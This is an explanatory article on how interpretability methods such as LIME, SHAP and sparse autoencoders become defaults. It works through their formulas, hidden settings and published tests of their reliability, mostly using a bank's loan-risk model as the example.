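# How Explanation and Interpretability Methods Become Defaults Regardless of Suitability

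## What an explanation method does, and when one counts as a default

In machine learning, an explanation method is a procedure that gives people an account of how a model arrives at its outputs. Researchers study these methods under the names explainable AI (XAI) and interpretability. They have proposed many, but LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and, since 2023, sparse autoencoders appear far more often than the rest. People disagree about whether these methods are common because of merit or habit. The answer matters because banks, hospitals and AI developers act on what the methods produce.

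The running example is a bank's model that estimates the risk that a loan applicant will fail to repay. Its input variables, called features, are facts about the applicant such as income, age and number of open accounts. If the estimated risk is too high, the bank refuses the loan, and the applicant may reasonably ask why.

The bank may be unable to answer, because its model is a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because of their complexity. A licensed scoring formula might fit on one page and still be a black box to everyone outside the firm that owns it.

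### Post hoc explanation and readable models

A bank that wants to give reasons for its decisions can build a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. Or it can train whatever model predicts best and then use a separate method to explain its outputs, which is called post hoc explanation.

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. A post hoc explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because if it did, the black box would be unnecessary. More complex models are also not always more accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs.

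Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept the distinction but warn that claims of readability need to be checked. Their example is attention, which lets a language model give some words more weight than others. Some researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible, but point out that large language models have no known readable design, so post hoc methods are often the only option. Rudin's case is therefore strong for the loan model, whose inputs are a table of meaningful variables, but much weaker for a chatbot.

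### Four methods in common use

The saliency map, the oldest of the four methods in its present form, is a heat map over an image or text that marks the parts said to matter to the model's output. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed such maps for image classifiers by ranking pixels by their influence on the score for a class. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the input. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods that divide a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint payoff among players.

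All three are forms of feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it contributed to an output. For the refused applicant, the result might be a bar chart in which low income counts heavily against the loan and a long credit history counts slightly in its favour. SHAP and similar methods also need reference data to represent absent features, because a model that requires an income figure as input cannot run without one.

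Sparse autoencoders are used instead to interpret a neural network's activations, the long lists of intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Single positions in those lists are hard to interpret because one position often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites the activations as a sum of a few of them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, drawing on research on sparse representations dating back to the 1990s. One direction they found responded only to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next. Researchers also call these directions features, so "feature" means an input variable in the loan model and a learned direction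 in a sparse autoencoder.

### What "why?" can mean

The applicant's question has several readings, and a good answer to one can be a bad answer to another.

On one reading, the question is which inputs the model used. Feature attribution suits this question, but the answer depends on how the attribution is computed. Suppose the bank left postcode out of its model, but postcode is correlated with income. One way of computing Shapley values gives postcode no credit because the model never uses it, while another gives it some credit because postcode carries information about income. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), who include both of SHAP's creators, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each version is right for a different purpose. They trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features under both versions. Then they reset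 up to ten of the top-ranked features to their average values. Predicted risk fell much further when they followed the version that credits only features the model uses. The experiment measures how the model responds, not what applicants could do, since the features included age, which applicants cannot change.

An analyst at the bank might instead want to know what is true of the world, such as whether low income really leads people to miss payments. Chen and colleagues studied a similar question using gene measurements from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, trained a model to predict it, and checked which version of the scores recovered more of the 40. This time the version that spreads credit among correlated inputs did better. Their model tended to rely on one gene from a correlated group, so an explanation limited to the genes the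 model used could miss the one that affected the response. Spreading the credit helps a biologist list candidates for further tests, though it also gives credit to genes that are only correlated with the causal ones.

The applicant may instead want to know what would change the decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) propose answering with a counterfactual, such as "the bank refused the loan at an income of £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000". This doesn't require explaining the model's internal logic. In their account, an explanation can help the person affected understand a decision, contest it, or learn how to get a better one next time.

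Readers cannot reliably get the same advice from a chart of attribution scores. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for SHAP and similar methods, a positive score for a feature does not in general imply that raising the feature will raise the output. Consider a made-up model with one feature, the number of previous loans. Its approval score is 0.2 for people with no loans, 0.6 for people with two, and 0.5 for people with three. If the reference data consist of people with no loans, an applicant with two gets an attribution of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4. That score is correct as a comparison with the reference data, but an applicant who took it as encouragement to borrow a third time would lower their chance of approval.

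The features that are useful for advice can also differ from those that give grounds for complaint. Freiesleben and König (2023) give the example of age in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* Nobody can become younger to get a loan, so advice about what to change should leave age out, but an applicant who suspects age discrimination needs an explanation that includes it.

Finally, a developer may ask "why?" to find out whether the model is flawed. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A rough explanation was good enough because the developers could confirm the problem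 in the data. A refused applicant can't check an explanation this way, and may spend a year paying off the wrong debt if it is inaccurate.

In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe that customers mostly want an explanation of a single decision, while developers, validators and regulators are more concerned with the model's overall behaviour.

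### Faithfulness

Even a method aimed at the right question can give a false answer. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had no connection to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor improved human performance can establish faithfulness.

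An explanation can match a model's outputs without correctly describing how the model produces them. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never receives race as an input. Similarly, an explanation of a loan decision could cite postcode when the model only uses inputs that correlate with it.

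Perfect faithfulness is too strict a requirement, however. An explanation loses information by simplifying, so it is always possible to find an input on which it disagrees with the model. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree and should be judged for a particular model, task and range of inputs. On that view, it would be wrong to reject a method because of one counterexample or to use it everywhere because of one success.

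### Defaults, suitability and bandwagons

A default is the method people use unless they have a specific reason not to. A method is suitable when there is evidence that it answers the question asked, for the model and data at hand. A default can also be suitable, so popularity alone is not evidence against a method. There are also good reasons to have defaults. If every bank explained its loan model with a different technique, a regulator could not easily compare them. Staff who learn to read one kind of chart also learn its usual failures and can pass that knowledge on. Widely used code has had many users to find its bugs, whereas a new method that fits the question better on paper may come with an implementation that nobody else has checked.

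Bandwagon adoption happens when organizations adopt a method because others have, beyond what its merits explain. A firm may fear looking odd without a tool that all its peers have, or fear that competitors are gaining something from it. Copying can be sensible if the earlier adopters tested the method carefully, because their choice is then useful information. It becomes a problem when the earlier adopters were copying too, which is most likely where the benefits are hard to measure, as they are with explanation methods. A bank finds out within a few years whether its risk estimates were right, but, as Freiesleben and König stress, there is generally no known correct explanation to compare with the one it got.

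To show that a method has become a default regardless of suitability, a critic has to establish that people use it widely, that they use it where it does not fit, and that they choose it for reasons other than its merit.

Wide use is the easiest to document, though the counts need careful interpretation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by British regulators, which found that financial firms used SHAP and feature importance, a general ranking of inputs, more than any other techniques. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 70.6% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had used feature attribution, but those respondents named 16 different feature attribution techniques. In that small sample, the default looks more like a type of explanation than a single tool.

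Misfit is harder to prove, because it requires a stated question and evidence that the method answers it badly or that a simpler rival answers it better. Researchers have deliberately built models that make LIME and SHAP produce almost any explanation, and some critics treat this as decisive evidence of misfit. Freiesleben and König disagree. They argue that each method correctly describes one aspect of a model and leaves others out, so these results show that explanations are hard to interpret and that users need more than one kind of evidence. Their defence of the methods is fair, but a bank that gives applicants SHAP scores as advice on how to qualify for a loan is still misusing them, even if it computed them accurately.

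The cause of adoption is the most contested of the three. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes how a research idea can win because it suits the software and hardware of its day rather than because it is better than its rivals. Explanation methods may have spread in a similar way, and respondents to the 2026 survey cited ease of implementation and popularity more often than rigorous research backing. Yet ease of use is partly a merit. A method that runs in minutes leaves time for other checks, and a better method is no use if nobody can get it to work. But if a method shows only which inputs mattered, its convenience doesn't make it suitable for deciding what to change. The most telling cases are those where people passed over a better-suited method that was just as easy to obtain. Where no such method exists, as may be true for some questions about large language models, heavy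 use of an imperfect tool can be a sensible stopgap.

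## How LIME and SHAP score a model's inputs

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by running the model on many altered versions of one input, recording how the output changes, and condensing the results into a score for each feature. The scores therefore depend on how the software alters the input. Often the programmer who set the defaults makes that choice, rather than the person who reads the scores.

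### LIME step by step

LIME first translates the input into a list of ones and zeros that a person can read. In a text, a one means that a particular word is present. In an image, it means that a patch of similar pixels keeps its original colours. In a table such as the bank's, it usually means that a feature stays in the same range as the applicant's own value. The procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues describe then has four steps:

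1. Make many altered copies of the input by switching a random selection of ones to zeros, which deletes words from a text or greys out patches of an image.
2. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few terms to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is the simple model g that minimises

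L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. In the linear version, L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered copies:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of ones and zeros, and D is a measure of distance. The kernel width, σ, sets how quickly a copy's weight falls as it gets further from x. Ω allows at most K non-zero coefficients, so that the reader sees only a few features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so the algorithm picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares.

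With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes. They acknowledged that the ones and zeros cannot capture some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", for example, no single patch of the image accounts for the label. They also acknowledged that if the model curves sharply even close to x, no straight line will imitate it well. But LIME can measure how well its line fits the altered copies, and they suggest showing that figure to the user.

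### Settings that users rarely see

The kernel width defines what "near x" means, yet most users never set it. LIME's official documentation lists the default as "None", so the package calculates a value. In Hugging Face's copy of the source code, *lime tabular*, that value is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. The version for the programming language R uses the square root itself, according to *LIME and Neighborhood*, a teaching text from SLDS LMU in Munich. For a loan model with ten features, the two widths are about 2.4 and 3.2. In the formula above, a copy at distance 3 from the applicant gets a weight of 0.20 with the first default and 0.41 with the second.

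Larger changes to the width can reverse an explanation. *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) explained one prediction of a model trained on a small wine dataset. Raising the width from 0.75 to 100 reordered the features, and lowering it to 0.1 gave every feature a score of zero. At that width, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of exp(−100), so the line has almost nothing to fit. *BayLIME* (2020) reports that there is no effective way to find the best setting, although a few trials usually give a sensible range.

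How LIME makes the copies also matters. According to a tutorial by LIME's author on nbviewer, a site that displays code notebooks, the package computes the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of each column in a table separately, so it can pair an age of 20 with a credit history of 30 years. It also sorts values into quartiles, so incomes of £31,000 and £39,000 may count as identical. In the tutorial's example, the user supplies the data, the column names and the number of features to display, but no kernel width.

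*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) proves that with enough copies the scores settle on fixed values, but those values still depend on the kernel width and the number of ranges per column. A user who reruns LIME and gets the same chart can conclude that the sampling noise is small, but not that the settings are right.

### The Shapley formula

SHAP takes its rule for dividing credit from game theory. Suppose that M players can form any team, and that v(S) is the payoff a team S would earn. The Shapley value of player i is

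φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every team S that lacks player i, and s is the size of that team. The second bracket is what player i adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. A player's score is thus their average contribution over all orders of arrival.

In a user study, Lundberg and Lee described three men who answer quiz questions and together earn $1 for each question the best of them gets right. The men get 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earn $5. The best player adds $5 if he arrives before the second-best and $1 if he arrives after him, an average of $3. The second-best adds $4 or nothing, an average of $2. The third man never adds anything. Lundberg and Lee found that people's own divisions of credit, in this story and one about symptoms of illness,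 were closer to Shapley values than to the results of rival methods. This makes the rule plausible, in the sense used above, but doesn't show that it is faithful to any model.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four axioms that the Shapley value alone satisfies:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the full payoff, less whatever the empty team would earn.
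- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every team get the same score.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any team gets zero.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, each player's scores add too, and multiplying all the payoffs by a number multiplies the scores by it.

### From a prediction to a game

SHAP applies the formula by treating features as players and the prediction as the payoff. The payoff of the empty team is the model's average prediction. If that average is a 10% risk of default and the prediction for the refused applicant is 35%, the scores divide the 25-point difference among the applicant's features.

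The payoffs of the teams in between are harder to define. They require a prediction for someone whose income is known but whose age is not. SHAP gets one by filling in the absent features with many plausible values and averaging the outputs. There are two common ways to choose those values:

- Independent filling-in draws the absent features from the reference data without regard to the known ones. Researchers also call this the marginal or interventional approach.
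- Conditional filling-in draws them only from cases that match the known features. Researchers also call this the observational approach.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by averaging the model's output over the missing features, conditional on the known ones. These conditional averages are hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated them by assuming that the features are independent. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) notes that the most widely used packages compute the version that assumes independence. Someone who cites the 2017 definition and runs one of those packages may therefore report scores that follow a different definition.

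### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula needs a payoff for every possible team. Twenty features make more than a million teams, and each payoff is itself an average over many runs of the model. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for any kind of model, reduces the work by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's. They proved that LIME's procedure gives exactly the Shapley values if it uses squared error, drops the complexity penalty Ω, and weights each team of size s by

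(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of teams of that size. With four features, teams of one or three get a weight of 0.25 and teams of two get 0.125. The empty and full teams get infinite weight, which forces the fitted line to match both the average prediction and the actual one. Very small and very large teams count most, so KernelSHAP can sample mainly those and still get a good estimate.

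The two methods also weight the copies differently. LIME gives little weight to a copy that has lost most of its original features, because it is far from x, whereas KernelSHAP gives a copy with one original feature left as much weight as a copy with one missing. Aas and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a driver's predicted crash risk. SHAP explains how that risk differs from the average over all licensed drivers, while LIME explains how it differs from the average over similar drivers. The two can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

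TreeSHAP is faster but works only for models built from decision trees, which are common for tabular data. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) first describes a simple method for filling in absent features. When a tree splits on a known feature, the method follows the applicant's branch. When the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every team takes time proportional to TL2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of end points in any tree and M is the number of features. TreeSHAP tracks all the teams in one pass and takes time proportional to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. For 100 features and a depth of 10, this reduces a factor of about 10³⁰ to 100. TreeSHAP explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees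 in 0.08 seconds.

This speed is an advantage, and unlike KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP has no sampling noise. But TreeSHAP has two versions that can produce different scores. In 2019 the default version followed the tree's branches as described above, while an optional version enforced independence (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019, *Explainable AI for Trees*). *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 24 algorithms, classes the branch-following version as a rough estimate of conditional scores and the optional one as an estimate of independent scores. Two analysts can therefore report different TreeSHAP scores for the same loan.

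### What the uniqueness theorem proves

Lundberg and Lee presented SHAP as the only method of its kind with three desirable properties. Local accuracy means the scores add up to the prediction. Missingness means a feature missing from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score does not fall.

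The theorem as printed mistakenly treats symmetry as redundant. Lundberg and Lee held that the other properties make it unnecessary, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample. Suppose either of two features alone adds 1 to a model's output and both together add 3. A rule that removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop gives them 2 and 1. This rule has all three properties but gives unequal credit to features that contribute equally, whereas the Shapley value gives each 1.5. Van Batenburg proves a corrected version of the theorem that includes symmetry. The correction doesn't change the standard Shapley values, so people who already use them are unaffected.

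A more serious limit is that the theorem applies only after someone has defined the game. It proves that only one division of given payoffs satisfies the axioms, but it does not determine what payoff a team should get when some features are absent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this is often the "most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue that the variety of possible games makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That overstates the case, since the theorem still rules out other ways to divide the same payoffs. But it cannot justify preferring one game to another, so a bank that defends its scores by citing the axioms has not justified its choice of game.

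### The same prediction with two sets of scores

A model with two inputs can show the difference. The first input, x₁, is an applicant's income, and the second, x₂, is the average income in their postcode area. Both are normally distributed, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model's score is f = x₁, so it ignores the postcode. The applicant is one standard deviation above average on both inputs, so the inputs are (1, 1) and the score is 1.

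Three of the four payoffs are the same in both games. The average output is 0 when nothing is known, and the output is 1 when income is known, with or without the postcode. The games differ when only the postcode is known. Independent filling-in draws incomes from the whole population, where the average income is 0. Conditional filling-in draws them from people who live in equally prosperous areas, where the average income is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

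| Known features | Payoff, independent | Payoff, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Postcode only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two orders of arrival, so each score is the average of two contributions. With independent filling-in:

- Income: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
- Postcode: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

With conditional filling-in:

- Income: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6
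- Postcode: ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

Both pairs add up to 1, as efficiency requires, and the dummy axiom holds in both games. The postcode is not a dummy player in the conditional game, because it raises the payoff from 0 to 0.8 when it is added first. It is a dummy only in the informal sense that the model doesn't use it, but the Shapley axioms apply to the game's payoffs rather than to the model.

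The applicant can learn from the independent scores how the model's output responds to the values the bank enters. The conditional scores instead measure how much each fact helps someone predict the output.

### The case for each choice

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes a causal argument for independent filling-in. It treats a model's inputs as causes of its output. To find out what one input does, an experimenter sets it by hand and lets the others vary as they normally would. Typing a new postcode into the bank's system does not change the income field, so the calculation should not change the incomes either. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's definition is wrong, and the calculation they

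 offered as an approximation is the right one. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates.

Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional scores can lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a model uses a feature it was required to ignore, because that feature may still receive substantial credit. Their linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten available features, but conditional filling-in gave those seven non-zero scores. They propose an axiom, defined on the model rather than the game, that a feature the model never uses should always score zero.

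Conditional scores are also hard to estimate because few people in a dataset may match an applicant exactly on even one continuous measure. If nobody does, the simplest estimate gives every feature an equal score, regardless of the model. Analysts can accept near matches or train a second model to estimate the averages, but both approaches require further choices.

Aas and colleagues defend conditional filling-in because the independent version evaluates the model on unrealistic cases. In the example above, about 16% of the postcodes it pairs with the applicant's income would be at −1 or lower, but only about one in 740 real people with that income lives in such an area. This does no harm when f = x₁, but a flexible model may behave erratically on combinations that were rare or absent in its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows the same problem in a plot of two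 correlated features, where some filled-in points lie well outside the training data.

Conditional scores may also help uncover indirect discrimination. A bank could remove a protected characteristic from its model and still rely on features that stand in for it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality on US health survey data without body mass index, and conditional scores still attributed importance to it because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. They add that a simple check of correlations can also find such stand-ins. A high conditional score is at most a reason to investigate, since it does not show whether the model relies on a stand-in or on a legitimate feature that happens to correlate with the protected characteristic.

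Some researchers would add knowledge of causes instead. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. If an analyst knows that the postcode influences income, the method can count only the order in which the postcode is added before income. With conditional filling-in, income then scores 0.2 and the postcode 0.8. But Chen, Covert and colleagues point out in their survey that analysts rarely know the causal relations among all their features. They recommend choosing between independent and conditional scores according to the question.

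The loan and leukaemia experiments by Chen and colleagues support that advice. Even where independent scores suit the question, as they do for the refused applicant, unrealistic combinations of inputs remain a drawback, so the bank should check how its model behaves on them.

### What the scores can and cannot answer

- Did the model use this feature? A non-zero independent SHAP score shows that it did, provided that the calculation is exact. A zero does not show the opposite. In a linear model, an applicant whose income equals the average in the reference data gets zero for income, however heavily the model relies on it.
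- How much does this feature reveal about the model's output? Conditional SHAP scores address this, as far as the analyst can estimate the conditional averages.
- Why did this applicant get a different result from other people? SHAP can answer, but only relative to the people in the reference data. In the worked example, replacing the general population with applicants whose average income is 1 would cut the independent score for income from 1 to 0.
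- How does the model behave close to this case? LIME addresses this, as far as a straight line fits the model there and the kernel width captures what the user means by "close".
- Does this feature cause the outcome in the world? Neither method can tell. Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, trained four models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using the same 1,500 people and ten features. The models were about equally accurate, but SHAP ranked body mass index third in one and last in two others.
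- What should the applicant change? Neither method gives reliable advice. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model that multiplies independent features whose averages are zero, and shows that they all get the same score whatever their values. With two features at 0.1 and 10, the output is 1 and each scores 0.5. Raising the smaller one by 1 adds 10 to the output, while raising the larger one by 1 adds only 0.1.

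## What tests of LIME and SHAP have found

The correct explanation of a real black-box model is not known, so researchers test LIME and SHAP on synthetic data whose workings they know, compare methods with one another, or observe people using the scores. All three kinds of test have revealed serious problems, though LIME and SHAP are not always the cause.

### A simulation with a known answer

In June 2026, Cickovic and Serafino, two Bank of England staff, published a test on invented data in *Explainability in machine learning*, a post on the staff blog that gives their own views rather than the Bank's. They generated two datasets, each with 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and mildly correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.2, a pattern the post describes as typical of credit-risk data. In both datasets, the outcome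 was a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, so the correct ranking of the features was the order of their weights.

Cickovic and Serafino fitted linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and neural network models to each dataset. They then ranked the features with SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence plots. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy drops when one feature's values are shuffled. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. Cickovic and Serafino ran the simulation 500 times and compared the rankings of the top ten features using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

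With independent features, all four methods recovered the order almost perfectly. With mildly correlated features, the median correlation typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs gave negative values. In many runs, a feature with one of the three largest weights fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no weight moved up. A bank has one dataset rather than 500, so it cannot tell whether its own ranking is accurate.

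### Is the method or the model at fault?

Explanations in this simulation were scored against the weights that generated the data, but LIME and SHAP explain a fitted model, which may have learned something else. Suppose default risk depends only on an applicant's income, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the average income in their postcode area. If both inputs are on the same scale, a model that averages them will track the true risk closely, with a correlation of about 0.95. SHAP scores calculated as if the inputs were independent would give the two equal importance overall. That describes the model correctly, but it would count as an error in the simulation because the postcode average had no weight in generating the data.

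Cickovic and Serafino could have used the linear regressions to separate SHAP's errors from the model's. For a linear model, a feature's independent SHAP score is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If all the features have the same spread, ranking them by the average size of their scores gives the same order as ranking them by the size of their fitted coefficients, however strongly the features are correlated. Cickovic and Serafino do not compare the scores with the coefficients, so their result shows that the whole procedure, from data to model to explanation, can be a poor guide to the data, but not that SHAP misdescribed the models.

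Other studies suggest that much of the variation in explanations comes from the choice of model. In the heart attack study described earlier, the three most important features were the same for all four models, but the other seven differed. Salih and colleagues also trained four models to predict whether 500 airline passengers were satisfied, using 22 features. According to SHAP, travel class mattered most in two models, in-flight wifi in a third and online boarding in the fourth. The models' accuracies ranged from 84% to 91%.

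Rankings can change even when the analyst keeps the same kind of model and the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, retrained models from different random starting points and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also proved that no ranking can have all three of the following properties when features are strongly related:

- It is faithful, meaning that it matches the order in which the model relies on the features.
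- It is stable, meaning that retraining does not change it.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order.

In the proof, two features carry nearly the same information. Training can then produce equally good models that rank them in opposite orders, so no single ranking can match both.

Caraker and colleagues say that SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model, and that the mistake is to rely on one model. They propose averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models, which cut the rate of reversals to below 1%. The drawback is that interchangeable features come out tied. Averaging suits an analyst who wants to know which facts generally help to predict default, but it is less useful to the refused applicant, because only one of the models made the decision.

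### Drawing conclusions about the world

Many researchers nevertheless treat scores from one model as findings about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business research papers that cited SHAP or LIME and found 150 that had used them to explain a model. Of those 150, 42% drew conclusions about the data, such as which features of a phone customers prefer, and another 15% used ambiguous wording. Such conclusions were no less common in good journals, which published 76% of the papers that drew them and about 73% of the whole sample.

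Ragodos and colleagues tested SHAP on 5,000 invented loan applicants, each with ten features, and used a linear rule to decide whom to approve. They trained a neural network that predicted 86% of the decisions correctly, then used SHAP to explain why it approved one applicant, John. The rule gave credit score the most weight, but SHAP ranked John's late payments first. SHAP also gave his being married a negative score, although marriage slightly helped applicants under the rule.

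These two results have different causes. The rule counts late payments against an applicant, with a coefficient of −0.75. John had none and the average applicant had 12, which puts him 1.73 standard deviations below average. Even if SHAP explained the rule itself, it would give this feature a score of −0.75 × −1.73 = +1.3. The positive sign correctly indicates that his clean record helped him. It is misleading only if a researcher takes it to mean that late payments help people get loans. The negative score for marriage can't be explained this way, because John was above average on that feature and its true coefficient was positive. Either the network had learned the wrong relationship or the explanation had distorted it.

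Ragodos and colleagues then generated 100 datasets with between 3 and 100 independent features, again with linear rules, and checked how often each score had the same sign as the true coefficient. With more than 20 features, SHAP's signs generally matched less than half the time, and LIME's matched close to half the time. A result near half follows from SHAP's formula, because about half of all people are below average on a symmetrically distributed feature, and for them a correct SHAP score has the opposite sign to the coefficient. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about SHAP's faithfulness, but strong evidence against the way the business papers used it.

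The same defense does not apply to LIME, since its coefficients are supposed to describe slopes. Ragodos and colleagues proved that LIME recovers the true coefficients of a linear model if it makes enough altered copies and does not sort values into ranges. In practice, LIME was used to explain an imperfect neural network from a limited number of copies.

They also tested some repairs:

- Dividing each SHAP score by the applicant's distance from the average, which turns it back into an estimate of the coefficient, raised the typical rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6 on the loan data.
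- Raising both LIME's kernel width and its number of copies to 10,000 improved its results.
- Averaging over ten neural networks improved LIME's results but made no significant difference to SHAP's.
- Averaging SHAP and LIME scores together did not help.

Some scores still had the wrong sign when the network's predictions were almost perfect, because a model can predict accurately using different relationships from those that produced the data. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the scores to propose hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means.

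### When methods disagree

When the correct explanation is unknown, checking one method against another may not help, because the methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed about whether a past bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

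The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which signs. They did not mind that the numbers differed, because they knew that LIME and SHAP use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position. If one explanation lists income, age and debt as its top three and another lists age, income and debt, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 1/3.

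Researchers applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to models for tabular, text and image data. Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. Where a method relied on random samples, the researchers used enough for its scores to stabilize, so sampling noise does not explain the results.

On a table of 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features, the methods agreed best on which features belonged in the top five. But two random rankings of seven features would share 71% of their top fives on average, so high feature agreement means little here. Rank correlation is more informative, and for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods it was negative for at least some defendants. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs. But LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images, with feature agreement of 0.95 and rank correlation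 of 0.90 when both scored the same ready-made patches of each picture.

LIME and SHAP compare an applicant with different groups of people, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Both also fill in missing values without regard to correlations, and a shared flaw like this means they can agree and still be wrong. An analyst who sees two conflicting charts may not know which one answers the question.

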